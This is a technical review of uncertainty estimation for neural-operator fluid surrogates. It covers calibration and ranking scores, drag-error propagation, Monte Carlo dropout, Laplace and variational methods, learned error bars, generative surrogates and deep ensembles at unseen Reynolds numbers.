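Error bars that are four times too narrow score much worse on NLPD than error bars that are four times too wide. On CRPS, the wide error bars score worse than the narrow ones, and worse even than reporting no uncertainty at all. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data, so the score has to be chosen to fit the application. NLPD is more sensitive to overconfidence, so it better suits a user worried about this at a new Reynolds number. Both scores also depend on how accurate the mean is, so a model can score better than another on either one despite having worse error bars.

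### Error ranking

A signal with the wrong scale may still point to the right places. Spearman's rank correlation tests this by ranking the N points once by σ and once by |e|. If dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of point i, and there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (N(N² − 1))

A value of 1 means that the two orders agree completely, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. Here is an invented airfoil with four regions:

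| Region | Error | Stated σ | Rank by error | Rank by σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 1% | 0.1% | 1 | 1 |
| Upper surface | 2% | 0.3% | 2 | 3 |
| Lower surface | 5% | 0.2% | 3 | 2 |
| Wake | 9% | 0.8% | 4 | 4 |

Ranking the regions by σ and by error gives the same order except for two regions that swap, so ρ = 0.8. The errors are 7 to 25 times larger than σ, so the error bars are useless as intervals, but a user who refined the mesh first where σ is largest would still start in the region with the largest error.

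Ilg, Çiçek and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Estimates and Multi-Hypotheses Networks for Optical Flow*, introduced a measure that copies a practical decision, namely which predictions to throw away. (Optical flow is the apparent motion between two images.) It works as follows:

1. Discard the fraction f of predictions with the largest σ, and compute the mean error E(f) of the rest.
2. Do the same with an oracle that discards the largest true errors first, which gives E*(f).
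3. Repeat for every f from 0 to 1 and integrate the gap.

AUSE = ∫₀¹ [E(f) − E*(f)] df

AUSE stands for area under the sparsification error curve, and a value of 0 means the signal ranks the errors perfectly. In the airfoil example, the wake is removed first under both the signal's ranking and the oracle's, and the mean error falls from 4.25% to 2.67%. The upper surface is next in the signal's ranking, and removing it leaves a mean error of 3%. The lower surface is next in the oracle's, and removing it leaves 1.5%. The two curves agree at the other steps. Dividing the gap between them by the starting error of 4.25% and joining the steps with straight lines gives an AUSE of about 0.09.

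AUSE values from different papers are seldom comparable because the items being sorted can differ. *Probabilistic Pyramidal Optical Flow via Iterated Extended Kalman Filtering over Image Resolutions* (2026) pools all the pixels of a dataset. Tangsali and colleagues sort whole cases for AUSE, but compute Spearman's correlation over the points within each case. The difference matters at a new Reynolds number because a map that always marks the wake as more uncertain than the upstream flow can rank points well within every case without helping to distinguish cases predicted well from cases predicted poorly.

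Even a perfect signal does not reach a rank correlation of 1. If σ is exactly the standard deviation from which nature draws the error, some errors will be small where σ is large. Suppose the logarithm of σ varies over the test points as a Gaussian with standard deviation s. The logarithms of σ and |e| then correlate at

s / √(s² + π²/8)

which is 0.67 for s = 1 and 0.41 for s = 0.5, and the rank correlation is similar. A score of 0.6 may therefore be close to the best possible on one test set and mediocre on another where the difficulty varies more. For the same reason, Pernot (2022), in *Confidence curves for UQ validation*, proposes to replace the oracle with a reference curve computed from errors drawn at random with standard deviation σ. A comparison with this curve also tests calibration, which the oracle cannot do.

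The third ranking measure is n-MeRCI, the normalised mean rescaled confidence interval, which Moukari, Simon and colleagues (2019), in *n-MeRCI*, developed for estimating depth from photographs. It first finds the factor λ, the 95th percentile of |e|/σ, that stretches the error bars until they contain 95% of the errors. It then compares their average width with two extremes:

n-MeRCI = (mean of λσ − MAE) / (E₉₅ − MAE)

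MAE is the mean absolute error and E₉₅ the 95th percentile of the absolute errors. If σ equals |e| at every point, λ is 1 and the score is 0. If σ is the same everywhere, the score is 1, and a score above 1 is worse than having no signal. Unlike Spearman's correlation, n-MeRCI depends on the relative sizes of the uncertainties as well as their order, so squaring every σ would change it.

*Using Uncertainty Quantification to Characterize and Improve Out-of-Domain Learning for PDEs* (Mouli, Maddix et al., 2024) applies the measure to neural operators outside their training range. Its printed formula has the largest error in place of E₉₅, so a constant σ no longer scores 1. For 10,000 Gaussian errors, whose largest is typically about four standard deviations, a constant σ scores about 0.36. A score well below 1 therefore need not mean that the signal is informative.

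### Detection and growth at a new Reynolds number

To test whether a signal can tell new cases from familiar ones, a developer gives each case a single score s, such as σ averaged over the field, and flags the cases above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more new cases and raises more false alarms. The ROC curve plots the first rate against the second, and the area under it has a simple meaning:

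AUROC = P(s_new > s_familiar) + ½ P(s_new = s_familiar)

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen new case has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one. A value of 1 means some threshold separates the two groups perfectly, 0.5 means the uncertainty separates them no better than chance, and a value below 0.5 means the new cases tend to have lower uncertainty.

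AUROC depends only on how the uncertainty estimates rank the cases. If every familiar case gets an estimate of 2.0% and every new case gets 2.1%, AUROC is 1, whatever the actual errors are. It measures how well the estimates separate new cases from familiar ones, not how well they predict error, and a familiar case can still have a large error.

Tangsali and colleagues therefore define a second measure, the growth ratio:

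GR = (σ_new / σ_familiar) / (RMSE_new / RMSE_familiar)

where σ is the average stated deviation and RMSE the root-mean-square error on each group of cases. At GR = 1 the uncertainty has kept pace with the error. When σ varies little within each group, the ratio also predicts the loss of calibration, because z-RMS is then roughly RMSE/σ:

z-RMS_new ≈ z-RMS_familiar / GR

A growth ratio near 1 can be misleading if the model already predicts familiar cases badly. Its errors may have little room to grow, so an uncertainty signal that barely changes will appear to keep pace with them. The ratio should therefore be reported with the errors themselves.

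### A worked case

These numbers are invented, but the error rises by about as much as Shi measured for a tenfold step in Re. On familiar flows, the root-mean-square error and the stated deviation are both 2%. At a new Reynolds number, the error is 40% and the stated deviation is 10%. The errors are Gaussian, and the stated deviation hardly varies within each group. The last two columns show the same cases with every stated deviation multiplied by four.

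| | Familiar | New Re | Familiar, σ × 4 | New Re, σ × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 2% | 40% | 2% | 40% |
| Stated deviation | 2% | 10% | 8% | 40% |
| z-RMS | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Coverage of the 95% interval | 95% | 38% | ~100% | 95% |
| AUROC | – | 1 | – | 1 |
| Growth ratio | – | 0.25 | – | 0.25 |

At the new Reynolds number, the uncertainty estimate rose fivefold, from 2% to 10%, so a threshold of 5% catches every new case without a false alarm. But the actual error rose twentyfold, to 40%, so the estimate is too small by a factor of four. Its nominal 95% interval is ±19.6%, or 0.49 standard deviations of the actual error, and would contain only about 38% of the errors if they are Gaussian.

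### Why rescaling does not help

The usual repair for miscalibrated uncertainty is to multiply it by a constant. The developer takes held-out cases with known solutions and computes

c = √( mean of e²/σ² )

then replaces each σ by cσ. By construction, z-RMS on those cases becomes exactly 1. In the worked case the familiar flows already have a z-RMS of 1, so c = 1 and the repair changes nothing, while the intervals at the new Reynolds number remain four times too narrow.

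Choosing c = 4 would correct the intervals on the new flows, but it requires solutions at the new Reynolds number and makes the intervals on familiar flows four times too wide. No single constant suits both groups. The constant does not change the growth ratio, because it multiplies both σ_new and σ_familiar and cancels. It also does not change AUROC, Spearman's correlation, AUSE or n-MeRCI, provided that the same constant applies to all the values they compare. It changes only the measures of calibration and sharpness.

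A nonlinear rule could do more. For example, replacing σ with 0.55 σ^1.86 (σ in per cent) would leave 2% unchanged and turn 10% into 40%, while preserving every ranking because the rule is increasing. But that exponent comes from the error at the new Reynolds number. If σ is close to 2% on all the familiar cases, they provide almost no information about how to adjust a σ of 10%, so a rule fitted to them has to extrapolate, just as the surrogate does. *Structure-Aware Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification for Neural Operator PDE Surrogates* (2026) notes that its calibrated bands may lose their coverage under severe shift, and suggests detecting unfamiliar inputs separately, recalibrating periodically or using conservative fallback rules. Conformal prediction also sets its widths on held-out cases, and its guarantee depends on a condition that a new Reynolds number can violate.

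### From the field to the drag coefficient

The error bar on the drag coefficient depends on the correlations between errors as well as on the map of σ. For a surface divided into cells,

C_D = κ Σ Aᵢ [ (nᵢ · d) pᵢ + τᵢ · d ]

Here Aᵢ is the area of cell i, nᵢ its normal pointing into the body, d the drag direction, pᵢ the pressure, τᵢ the friction force per unit area on the body, and κ a constant that makes the sum dimensionless. Taking the pressure part alone and writing wᵢ = κAᵢ(nᵢ · d) for the weight of each cell, the variance is

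Var(C_D) = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ cᵢⱼ σᵢ σⱼ

where cᵢⱼ is the correlation between the errors in cells i and j. Adding up the error bars cell by cell keeps only the terms with i = j. Most of the missing terms are positive, because neighbouring cells on a smooth surface have weights of the same sign and positively correlated errors. NVIDIA accordingly describes the result as a lower bound.

In practice, the cell-by-cell sum is a lower bound on the uncertainty in drag, but this is not guaranteed. A pressure error that is the same over a whole closed body causes no drag error, because the force on the front cancels the force on the back, but the sum would still give a nonzero uncertainty. Errors that vary from region to region, as in a wake, do not cancel in this way.

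Tangsali and colleagues compared two ways of estimating the uncertainty in drag for 300 car shapes. The first computes the drag of each complete field that a method produces and takes the spread, which preserves the correlations between cells. The second sums the uncertainty cell by cell and ignores those correlations. For an ensemble of five networks, the first standard deviation was 15 to 22 times larger than the second. If errors were identical within patches of m equal cells and independent between patches, this factor would be √m, so the measured values correspond to patches of roughly 200 to 500 cells. For Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of one network, the factor was only about 1.1, so a single safety factor would not correct both methods.

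Wider intervals are not always more informative. In the same tests, stated drag uncertainty tracked actual drag error too inconsistently to rank the three methods. Each car also gives only one drag error, so if the true coverage is 95%, an estimate of it from 100 test cars has a standard error of about two percentage points, no matter how many cells the cars' surfaces have. And if a surrogate underestimates the drag of every car by the same amount, the errors are all equal and no uncertainty estimate can rank them. Such a bias does not affect a comparison between two designs, but it makes the reported drag of each one wrong. Comparing a few predictions with solver runs is enough to reveal it.

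## What do Monte Carlo dropout, Bayesian weights and learned error bars measure?

Training a neural operator produces one set of weights, although many others would fit the training flows about as well. Bayesian methods make predictions with a sample of these sets and use the spread of the predictions as the uncertainty estimate. Another approach, which takes less computation, trains a single network to estimate the size of its own error. Either can give useful error bars on flows similar to those in training, but neither is guaranteed to widen them at a new Reynolds number.

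### Averaging over networks

Let θ stand for all the weights and D for the training data. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each set of weights in the light of the data:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D), with p(D) = ∫ p(D | θ) p(θ) dθ

The prior p(θ) represents what the developer assumes about the weights before training. The likelihood p(D | θ) measures how well the weights reproduce the training fields. Their product, divided by p(D), is the posterior p(θ | D). *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues, 2025) explains that if the errors are Gaussian, the negative logarithm of the likelihood is the squared-error loss, up to constants, and a Gaussian prior centred on zero adds the usual penalty on large weights. Ordinary training therefore looks for the single most probable θ, called the maximum a posteriori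 (MAP) estimate.

The Bayesian prediction uses every θ, weighted by its posterior probability:

p(u | a, D) = ∫ p(u | a, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

To approximate the predictive distribution, one draws T sets of weights from the posterior, runs the network with each, and takes the mean and standard deviation of the T predicted fields at every point.

Drawing the weights is the hard part. The integral p(D) runs over all the weights at once, and even Shi's small FNO had 466,000. Trying just two values for each would take 2^466,000 evaluations. Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits weights in proportion to their posterior probability, avoids the integral but needs a very large number of steps, each of which evaluates the fit to the training data. Practical methods therefore replace the posterior with a distribution that is easy to sample.

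Even the exact posterior could give a wrong prediction with low uncertainty at a new Reynolds number. Shi's models received vorticity frames without the viscosity. By the damping formula for a periodic box, wave number 4 keeps 53% of its amplitude over one time unit at a viscosity of 0.001, and 94% at 0.0001. This long wave carries a lot of energy, so training data at the higher viscosity tightly constrain the weight a network applies to it. Nearly all the networks that fit those data damp the wave by about half, so at the lower viscosity they predict similar, wrong values.

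### Dropout left on at prediction time

Dropout sets each unit of a network to zero with probability p at every training step and scales up the rest by 1/(1−p). Developers normally switch it off after training. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed in 2016 to leave it on and to treat the resulting networks as approximate samples from the posterior. The procedure, Monte Carlo dropout, has three steps:

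1. Train the network with its dropout layers.
2. For a new input, run the network T times with a fresh random mask each time.
3. Report the mean of the T fields as the prediction and their standard deviation at each point as the uncertainty.

*Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators* (2026) applies dropout in each layer of a Fourier neural operator, after summing the local and Fourier paths and before the nonlinear function. NVIDIA recommends 20 to 30 forward passes per case. A standard deviation estimated from T Gaussian samples has a relative error of about 1/√(2(T−1)), which is 16% for 20 passes and 35% for five. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty-Aware Virtual Sensing via Conformalized Neural Operators* (2025) adds dropout to a DeepONet, identifies the number of passes as a limit on accuracy, and calibrates the spread afterwards.

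More passes measure the spread more precisely, but they do not make it the right size. Consider a single layer whose output is the sum of wₖφₖ over its units, where φₖ is the value of unit k and wₖ its weight. Under dropout the output varies with

Var(û) = p/(1−p) · Σ wₖ² φₖ²

If 100 units contribute equally, the standard deviation is 2.3% of the output for p = 0.05 and 5% for p = 0.2. The formula includes neither the number of training flows nor a measure of how close the input is to them. Two networks with the same weights have the same spread, whether they were trained on 100 simulations or 10,000, and the developer sets the size of the spread by choosing p.

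Concrete dropout learns p for each layer instead. It replaces the on-off mask with a smooth function of p and a random number r between 0 and 1,

drop = sigmoid( [ln(p/(1−p)) + ln(r/(1−r))] / t )

For a small constant t this is nearly always close to 0 or 1, and it is close to 1 with probability p. It is smooth, so gradient descent can adjust p along with the weights.

The prediction loss on its own pushes p towards zero, because the squared error averaged over masks is (u − û)² + Var(û), so any spread raises the loss. The method therefore adds a penalty λ[p ln p + (1−p) ln(1−p)], which is lowest at p = ½. Suppose that the spread of one layer adds V p/(1−p) to the loss. The best p then satisfies

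ln((1−p)/p) = (V/λ) / (1−p)²

A ratio V/λ of 3 gives a dropout rate of about 4%, and a ratio of 10 gives one below 0.01%. In this simplified picture the developer chooses λ instead of the dropout rate p, and the error bars depend very steeply on λ. In NVIDIA's recipe λ is zero by default, and useful values run from 0.00001 to 0.001. NVIDIA advises logging the learned rates, because if a rate collapses towards zero, the uncertainty does too.

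Monte Carlo dropout can also fail because developers usually switch a network to evaluation mode before making predictions, which turns dropout off. All T passes then return the same field, and the standard deviation is exactly zero everywhere, with no error message. Switching only the dropout layers back to training mode fixes this.

### Where the noise goes in

The position and type of dropout affect the spatial pattern of the uncertainty. *Leveraging Stochastic Predictions of Bayesian Neural Networks for Fluid Simulations* (2022) trained a U-Net on steady flow past airfoils at Reynolds numbers from 0.5 million to 5 million. Ordinary dropout produced blurry cell-to-cell noise. Spatial dropout, which drops whole feature maps, produced smooth variations over large areas. The difference matters for drag because cell-to-cell noise largely cancels in a surface integral. That would explain why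 keeping the correlations between cells hardly widened dropout's drag uncertainty in the tests by Tangsali and colleagues.

*Structure-Aware Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification for Neural Operator PDE Surrogates* perturbs only the lifting layer, the small first network that turns the inputs into features. Its method A multiplies each feature channel by a random factor, zero with probability p and 1/(1−p) otherwise, that is the same at every point of the domain. Method B uses a Gaussian factor with the same variance. Both can be applied to an already trained network. The argument for this design is that noise in every layer disturbs the learned solver and shifts the mean prediction, whereas noise in the lifted features acts like an uncertain starting state.

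The first test used an FNO trained on 1,000 cases of Darcy flow, the slow seepage of a fluid through a porous material. Calibration on held-out data determined the scale of the bands.

| Method | Coverage | Mean band width (normalised) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout throughout, 20 passes | 99.0% | 2.34 | 11 min |
| Laplace approximation | 86.9% | 0.77 | 11 min |
| Deep ensemble | 99.8% | 1.73 | over 100 min |
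| Lifting layer, method A | 99.9% | 2.73 | 10.5 min |
| Lifting layer, method B | 99.7% | 2.03 | 10.5 min |

Method A has the widest bands on this test, contrary to the paper's claim of tighter bands than the usual baselines. Method B has narrower bands and higher coverage than ordinary dropout. The ensemble does better than B on both measures but takes about ten times the computing time.

The result on cars is stronger. The training data were simulations of air flowing past car shapes at 72 km/h, and the test used 100 unseen shapes. Method A's bands covered 96% of the pressure values, against 79% for ordinary dropout, and were slightly narrower. For velocity, both methods covered 99% of the values, but method A's bands were half as wide. Because the speed was fixed and all the shapes were cars, the Reynolds number hardly varied.

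A change of Reynolds number would be harder for this design to handle. In the Darcy FNO, the lifting layer holds 128 of about 1.2 million weights. The weights fitted to the training viscosity are in the Fourier layers, which are identical in every sample, so all the samples share the most important error.

### Gaussian approximations around one solution

The Laplace approximation starts from a trained network. Near the MAP weights θ*, the loss is roughly a quadratic bowl:

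L(θ) ≈ L(θ*) + ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*)

The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss L. The posterior is proportional to exp(−L), so near θ* it is approximately a Gaussian with mean θ* and covariance H⁻¹. The weights have little uncertainty in directions where the loss rises steeply.

For an FNO with 466,000 weights, H has about 10¹¹ distinct entries. Magnani, Krämer and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Bayesian Neural Operators*, apply the approximation only to the last layer, which in their architecture is linear. The prediction is then wᵀφ, where φ holds the features that the earlier layers compute at a point, and

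Var(û) = φᵀ H⁻¹ φ, with H = (1/s²) Σᵢ φᵢφᵢᵀ + κI

The sum runs over the training points, s² is the noise variance and κ is the strength of the prior. The method leaves the prediction unchanged and requires no retraining, only the calculation of H.

The formula treats the features as exact, so it measures only how well the data determine the final weights that combine them. Averaged over N training points, the variance is at most s²d/N, where d is the number of features. If every grid point counts as an independent observation, 1,000 simulations on a 64 × 64 grid give N = 4.1 million. With 64 features, the standard deviation is at most 0.4% of s. This helps to explain why the Laplace bands in the Darcy table are narrow and missed 13% of the true values even after calibration.

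*Linearization Turns Neural Operators into Function-Valued Gaussian Processes* (2024) covers FNOs, to which, it notes, earlier Laplace work on graph neural operators does not extend. It approximates the network as a linear function of its weights around θ*,

û(θ) ≈ û(θ*) + J(a) (θ − θ*)

where J(a) contains the derivatives of the predicted field with respect to the weights. A Gaussian distribution over the weights, with covariance Σ, then gives a Gaussian distribution over whole fields with covariance J Σ Jᵀ. This includes the correlations between points, so it can supply an error bar for drag.

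Weight uncertainty also shrinks as data accumulate, even if the error does not. Singh, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Learning inadequacy of Bayesian neural operators for PDE-constrained inference and design*, using Laplace-approximated operators on a reaction–diffusion equation. As the training set grew to 8,192 simulations, the error levelled off at about 6.5% for a DeepONet and 9.5% for a simpler architecture, while the estimated uncertainty kept falling. They also modelled the growth of brain tumours, where the sampled tumour outlines clustered tightly around a prediction in the wrong place. All the test inputs came from the training distribution.

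The remedy is to add a separate model of the remaining error, fitted to estimates obtained from the governing equations. With half as many full simulations, the corrected operators had errors of about 0.3% and larger uncertainty estimates than the uncorrected ones.

Variational inference fits a simple distribution q(θ) to the posterior during training, by maximising

E_q[ln p(D | θ)] − KL(q ‖ prior)

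The first term rewards weights that fit the data, and the second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises distance from the prior. Maximising this sum also minimises KL(q ‖ posterior), which heavily penalises q for placing probability where the posterior has almost none. A simple q therefore tends to cover only one region of good weights and to be too narrow. The most common q gives each weight an independent Gaussian. If two weights have a correlation of 0.99 in a Gaussian posterior, the best independent fit gives each a standard deviation about seven times too small.

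Modeling the covariance between all pairs of weights would avoid this, but it is feasible only for very small networks. Winovich, Daneker and colleagues (2025) argue in *Active operator learning with predictive uncertainty quantification for partial differential equations* that the 50 or more passes a Bayesian DeepONet needs can take longer than running the solver. They add that independent Gaussians have trouble reproducing the spatial correlations of the output.

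### Why the spread can stay narrow on an unseen flow

A neural network's loss has many separate low regions, and networks from different regions can agree on the training flows but differ on other flows. Dropout, the Laplace approximation and a single variational Gaussian all sample around one solution, so their samples tend to extrapolate in the same way. Deep ensembles train networks from different random starting weights to reach different regions, and they are the main alternative to dropout in the direct comparison by Mouli and colleagues.

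These methods also do not reliably measure distance from the training data. NVIDIA notes this for dropout and ensembles, whose spread reflects only how much the sampled networks disagree at the new input. Last-layer Laplace is a partial exception. Because H contains the features of the training points, the variance rises when a new flow produces a combination of features that training did not. But training at a single Reynolds number does not require a network to learn features that distinguish Reynolds numbers, and the variance stays small if a new flow produces features similar to those from training.

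Grogan and colleagues tested dropout and variational inference outside the training region on a turbulence closure, the part of a RANS solver that models the effect of the eddies. Their network has 963 weights and maps two measures of local strain and rotation to three coefficients. The correct coefficients come from an exact formula with two branches. They trained the network on one branch at a time and tested it on the whole range.

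With dropout, the root-mean-square error rose from 0.0008 for a network trained on the full range to 0.043 and 0.059 in the two tests. The paper's table lists the spreads as standard deviations, but they are inconsistent with the log scores in the same table unless they are read as variances. If they are variances, dropout's spread was 13 times smaller than its error in one test and 49 times smaller in the other.

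Part of the cause is the dropout rate of 0.1%. With 60 units to drop, about 94% of passes drop none and return the same output. The result therefore reflects a badly chosen rate, and a higher one would have widened the spread. Variational inference with a full covariance was much better calibrated. Its miscalibration area, which is 0 for perfectly calibrated intervals and 0.5 at worst, was 0.11 and 0.13, compared with 0.49 and 0.44 for dropout.

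The spread of both methods rose outside the training region. In the test with the larger errors, it grew with distance from the training data, but the largest errors were not at the farthest points. This may be because larger inputs tend to produce larger features, and the spread grows with the features. So the spread can rise on unfamiliar inputs and still be a poor indicator of how large the errors are and where they occur.

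*Quantifying model form uncertainty in Reynolds-averaged turbulence models* (2018) was an early test of Bayesian closures on flows that differed from the training flows in both geometry and Reynolds number. It used a backward-facing step and a cube on a wall, each at three Reynolds numbers. Grogan and colleagues note that an earlier Bayesian network also showed signs of overconfidence in RANS simulations.

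### Networks that predict their own error

A network trained on the negative logarithm of a Gaussian density can output a prediction m and an error bar s in one pass. The gradient of this loss with respect to m is (m − u)/s², where u is the true value, so the same error has a hundredth of the influence on m where s is ten times larger. Difficult regions such as wakes can therefore receive little correction. But a point where s shrinks almost to zero can dominate a training step, so developers often set a lower limit on s.

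Winovich and colleagues build this output into a DeepONet by splitting the last two layers of the branch and trunk networks into one copy for the mean and one for ln s. For an FNO, they train a second network alongside the first. They describe the method as mainly capturing aleatoric uncertainty. But they generated the data for their first tests by drawing a smooth random solution and applying the equation to it, so the data contain no noise and s measures model discrepancy in those tests.

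Their out-of-distribution test varied the length scale of the solutions. They trained on length scales from 0.20 to 0.30, on a domain about one unit across, and tested down to 0.133 and up to 0.367. On a nonlinear diffusion–reaction equation, the relative error was 1.0% at 0.30, 3.4% at 0.20 and 17% at 0.133. The predicted uncertainty rose with the error at short length scales and correctly stayed low at long ones, where the problem is easier and the error stayed near 1%.

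This is the best evidence for learned error bars under a shift, but the set-up favoured them. The error already tripled within the training range, so the network could learn that shorter structures go with larger errors. The input also revealed the shift, because the equation's source term grows roughly as one over the length scale squared. The second output continued a trend that was present in the data. A surrogate trained at a single Reynolds number, like Shi's, has no such trend to continue. At ten times that Reynolds number, both its s and its prediction are extrapolated far outside the range of the fit. NVIDIA warns that such a network can still be confidently wrong far from its training data.

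Even without a shift, the quality of the error bars depends on the problem. On the Poisson equation, the predicted and observed standard deviations agreed with an R² of 0.98. On waves in a star-shaped domain, the R² between predicted uncertainty and error was 0.73 for the DeepONet and 0.29 for the FNO. Winovich and colleagues also compared methods on a substance carried by a given flow, using FNOs trained on up to 750 of 5,000 cases. The table gives the share of points within one, two and three predicted standard deviations, and the time to evaluate all 5,000 cases.

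| Method | Within 1 | Within 2 | Within 3 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian target | 68% | 95% | 99.7% | – |
| Dropout, 25 passes | 55.6% | 78.8% | 90.3% | 16.2 s |
| Second network for s | 86.5% | 94.0% | 95.6% | 1.2 s |
| Ensemble of 15 FNOs | 86.1% | 97.1% | 99.1% | 9.6 s |

Dropout's intervals were too narrow at every confidence level. The learned error bar was too wide for most points and far too narrow for a few. With it, 4.4% of the points fell outside three standard deviations, about 16 times the share expected under a Gaussian distribution, so a user who checked only the 95% interval would miss the problem.

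### Learning the noise on held-out flows

A network that overfits has smaller errors on its training data than on new data, so an error bar learned from the training data is too small. Brito (2026), in *Direct Learning of Calibration-Aware Uncertainty for Neural PDE Surrogates*, addresses this with two noise scales, which learn from different data. The training set determines the network's weights and a "predictive" scale s_p. After every fifth step, a separate held-out set updates a "generalisation" scale s_g. If both are simple outputs of the network, the two losses are

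training: ½ [ ln(2π s_p²) + ((u − m)² + s_g²)/s_p² ]

held-out: ½ [ ln(2π(s_p² + s_g²)) + (u − m)²/(s_p² + s_g²) ]

Training s_g on the held-out loss raises it until the total variance matches the held-out mean squared error. On the first loss, s_g would fall to zero, because it only adds to that loss. If the scales are constant across the data, the solution is s_g² = (E_held − E_train)/2, where E is the mean squared error. With a root-mean-square error of 1% on the training data and 3% on the held-out data, s_g is 2%, s_p is 2.2% and the total standard deviation is 3%.

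Brito tested this on a one-dimensional chaotic equation, predicting one step ahead from partly masked fields. Calibration error was measured as the average gap between the nominal and actual coverage of intervals from 10% to 90%. With 40% of each field visible, it was 0.03 for the method and 0.11 for both dropout at a fixed rate of 10% and an ensemble of three networks. With the whole field visible, it was 0.06 for the method, 0.37 for dropout and 0.29 for the ensemble. The ensemble had the better log score in two of the four visibility settings, including the full field, so the gain is mainly in calibration. In a small test on car pressures, with 30 training and 50 held-out cases, the predicted uncertainty was high where the errors were large.

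The held-out flows are similar to the training flows, so the method learns the error on familiar cases. In the example above, if the error at a new Reynolds number were 40%, nothing in training would raise the 3% total. Brito did not test the method on an unseen regime or in a rollout, and leaves calibration over long rollouts to future work.

### Generative surrogates and the spread of turbulence

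A mean and a standard deviation at each point do not describe a whole flow field. Drawing each point separately from its own Gaussian gives speckle, with no vortices. Generative surrogates produce a different complete field for each random draw.

One type takes a random vector as an extra input and trains on a proper scoring rule such as the energy score,

ES = E‖U − u‖ − ½ E‖U − U′‖

where U and U′ are two independent generated fields and u is the solver's field. The first term pulls the samples towards the solver's field, and the second rewards differences between them. For a single number, the energy score equals the CRPS.

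A diffusion model generates a field by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time, typically over tens of steps. In training, the developer mixes a solver field with Gaussian noise of random strength, and the network learns to predict the noise from the mixture and the flow conditions, such as the previous frame and the Reynolds number. With 50 steps per field, 30 samples take 1,500 network evaluations. On the cylinder wakes of Platenburg and colleagues, where surrogates were only 3 to 16 times faster than the solver, generating 30 samples could take longer than solving the equations.

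The law of total variance separates two sources of spread:

Var(u | a) = E_θ[ Var(u | a, θ) ] + Var_θ( E[u | a, θ] )

The first term is the variation that each model predicts in the flow itself, and the second is the disagreement between models. A single diffusion model has fixed weights, so its samples estimate only the first term.

In turbulence the first term is large even for a perfect model. A small difference between two initial states grows roughly as e^(λt), where λ is the Lyapunov exponent, so a difference of 0.1% becomes as large as the flow's own fluctuations after a time of about 7/λ. After that, a correct surrogate should return widely differing fields for the same input, because no input specifies every eddy.

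The two sources can even affect the spread in opposite ways. A cylinder at a Reynolds number of 100 sheds vortices, and if the input does not fix the phase of the shedding, a correct generative model returns wakes at all phases, so its spread is wide. A model trained only on steady wakes, below a Reynolds number of 47, has seen just one steady solution for each condition. At 100 it is likely to return nearly the same steady wake in every sample, which makes its spread narrow even though its prediction is wrong.

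A user can separate uncertainty about the flow regime from chaotic variation by training several generative models and comparing statistics such as mean drag, because chaotic fluctuations average out over many samples. If drag fluctuates by 10%, the mean over 100 independent samples has a standard error of 1%, so a 5% difference between two models' mean drags is too large to attribute to those fluctuations. A small difference doesn't show that the models are accurate, since models trained on the same data can share an error.

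### Test errors reported as uncertainty

Some turbulence papers, including one by Zou and colleagues, use "uncertainty quantification" to mean the statistics of test errors. They evaluate statistical quantities such as kinetic energy and its distribution over wave numbers, which is the right choice for a chaotic flow because no model can predict individual eddies for long. They test with 30 random initial states, all at a Taylor-scale Reynolds number of about 100.

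They present these error statistics as a practical approximation to the Bayesian posterior, but the two measure different things. The posterior gives the spread of predictions for one flow as the weights vary, which can be computed without that flow's true solution. Test-error statistics summarize the errors of one trained network over many flows, so they don't provide an error bar specific to a new flow.

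## Why do ensembles do better outside the training range, and when do they fail?

Balaji Lakshminarayanan, Alexander Pritzel and Charles Blundell proposed deep ensembles in 2016. The developer trains the same network several times and compares the results, whereas dropout and the Laplace approximation sample around one trained solution. On simple equations, the spread of an ensemble has usually followed the error much better than those methods' estimates when a parameter left the training range. The spread can still be far too narrow, because networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake.

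### Several networks, one spread

The K networks, called members, share an architecture and a training set. Each starts from its own random weights and takes the training cases in its own random order, so each run ends with different weights. At every point of the field, the prediction is the mean of the members' outputs ûᵢ, and the uncertainty is their standard deviation s:

ū = (1/K) Σ ûᵢ

s² = 1/(K−1) Σ (ûᵢ − ū)²

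Where the training data determine the answer, every run must reproduce it, so s is small. Elsewhere, the runs may give different answers. The invented numbers below are three members' predictions of the velocity at one point in a wake, as a fraction of the inflow speed.

| Case | Members | Mean | s | Solver | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar flow | 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
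| New flow, members differ | 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| New flow, members share an error | 0.48, 0.50, 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

In the second case, the spread rises with the error, so the user can tell that the prediction is less reliable. In the third case, the error is 15 times the spread, and the spread makes the prediction look almost as safe as the one for the familiar flow.

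The spread covers only epistemic uncertainty. If each member also predicts its own error bar sᵢ, the two parts add up. *Physics Enhanced Deep Surrogates for the Phonon Boltzmann Transport Equation* (2025), a study of heat conduction, uses

total variance = (1/K) Σ sᵢ² + (1/K) Σ (ûᵢ − ū)²

Using K instead of K−1 in the second term would reduce the spread in the second case from 0.15 to 0.12. This difference matters only for small ensembles.

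Small ensembles also give unreliable intervals. Suppose the true value and the members' predictions are independent draws from the same Gaussian distribution. The nominal 95% interval ū ± 1.96 s then contains the true value about 90% of the time with ten members, 85% with five and 77% with three. This may partly explain why the three-member ensembles that Brito used as a baseline were poorly calibrated.

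### The comparison that set the question

Mouli and colleagues compared an ensemble of ten Fourier neural operators with last-layer Laplace, a network that predicts its own variance, and Monte Carlo dropout. Each method trained on 400 pairs of inputs and solutions. Most of the problems belong to one family, the generalised porous medium equation in one dimension:

∂u/∂t = ∇ · (k(u) ∇u)

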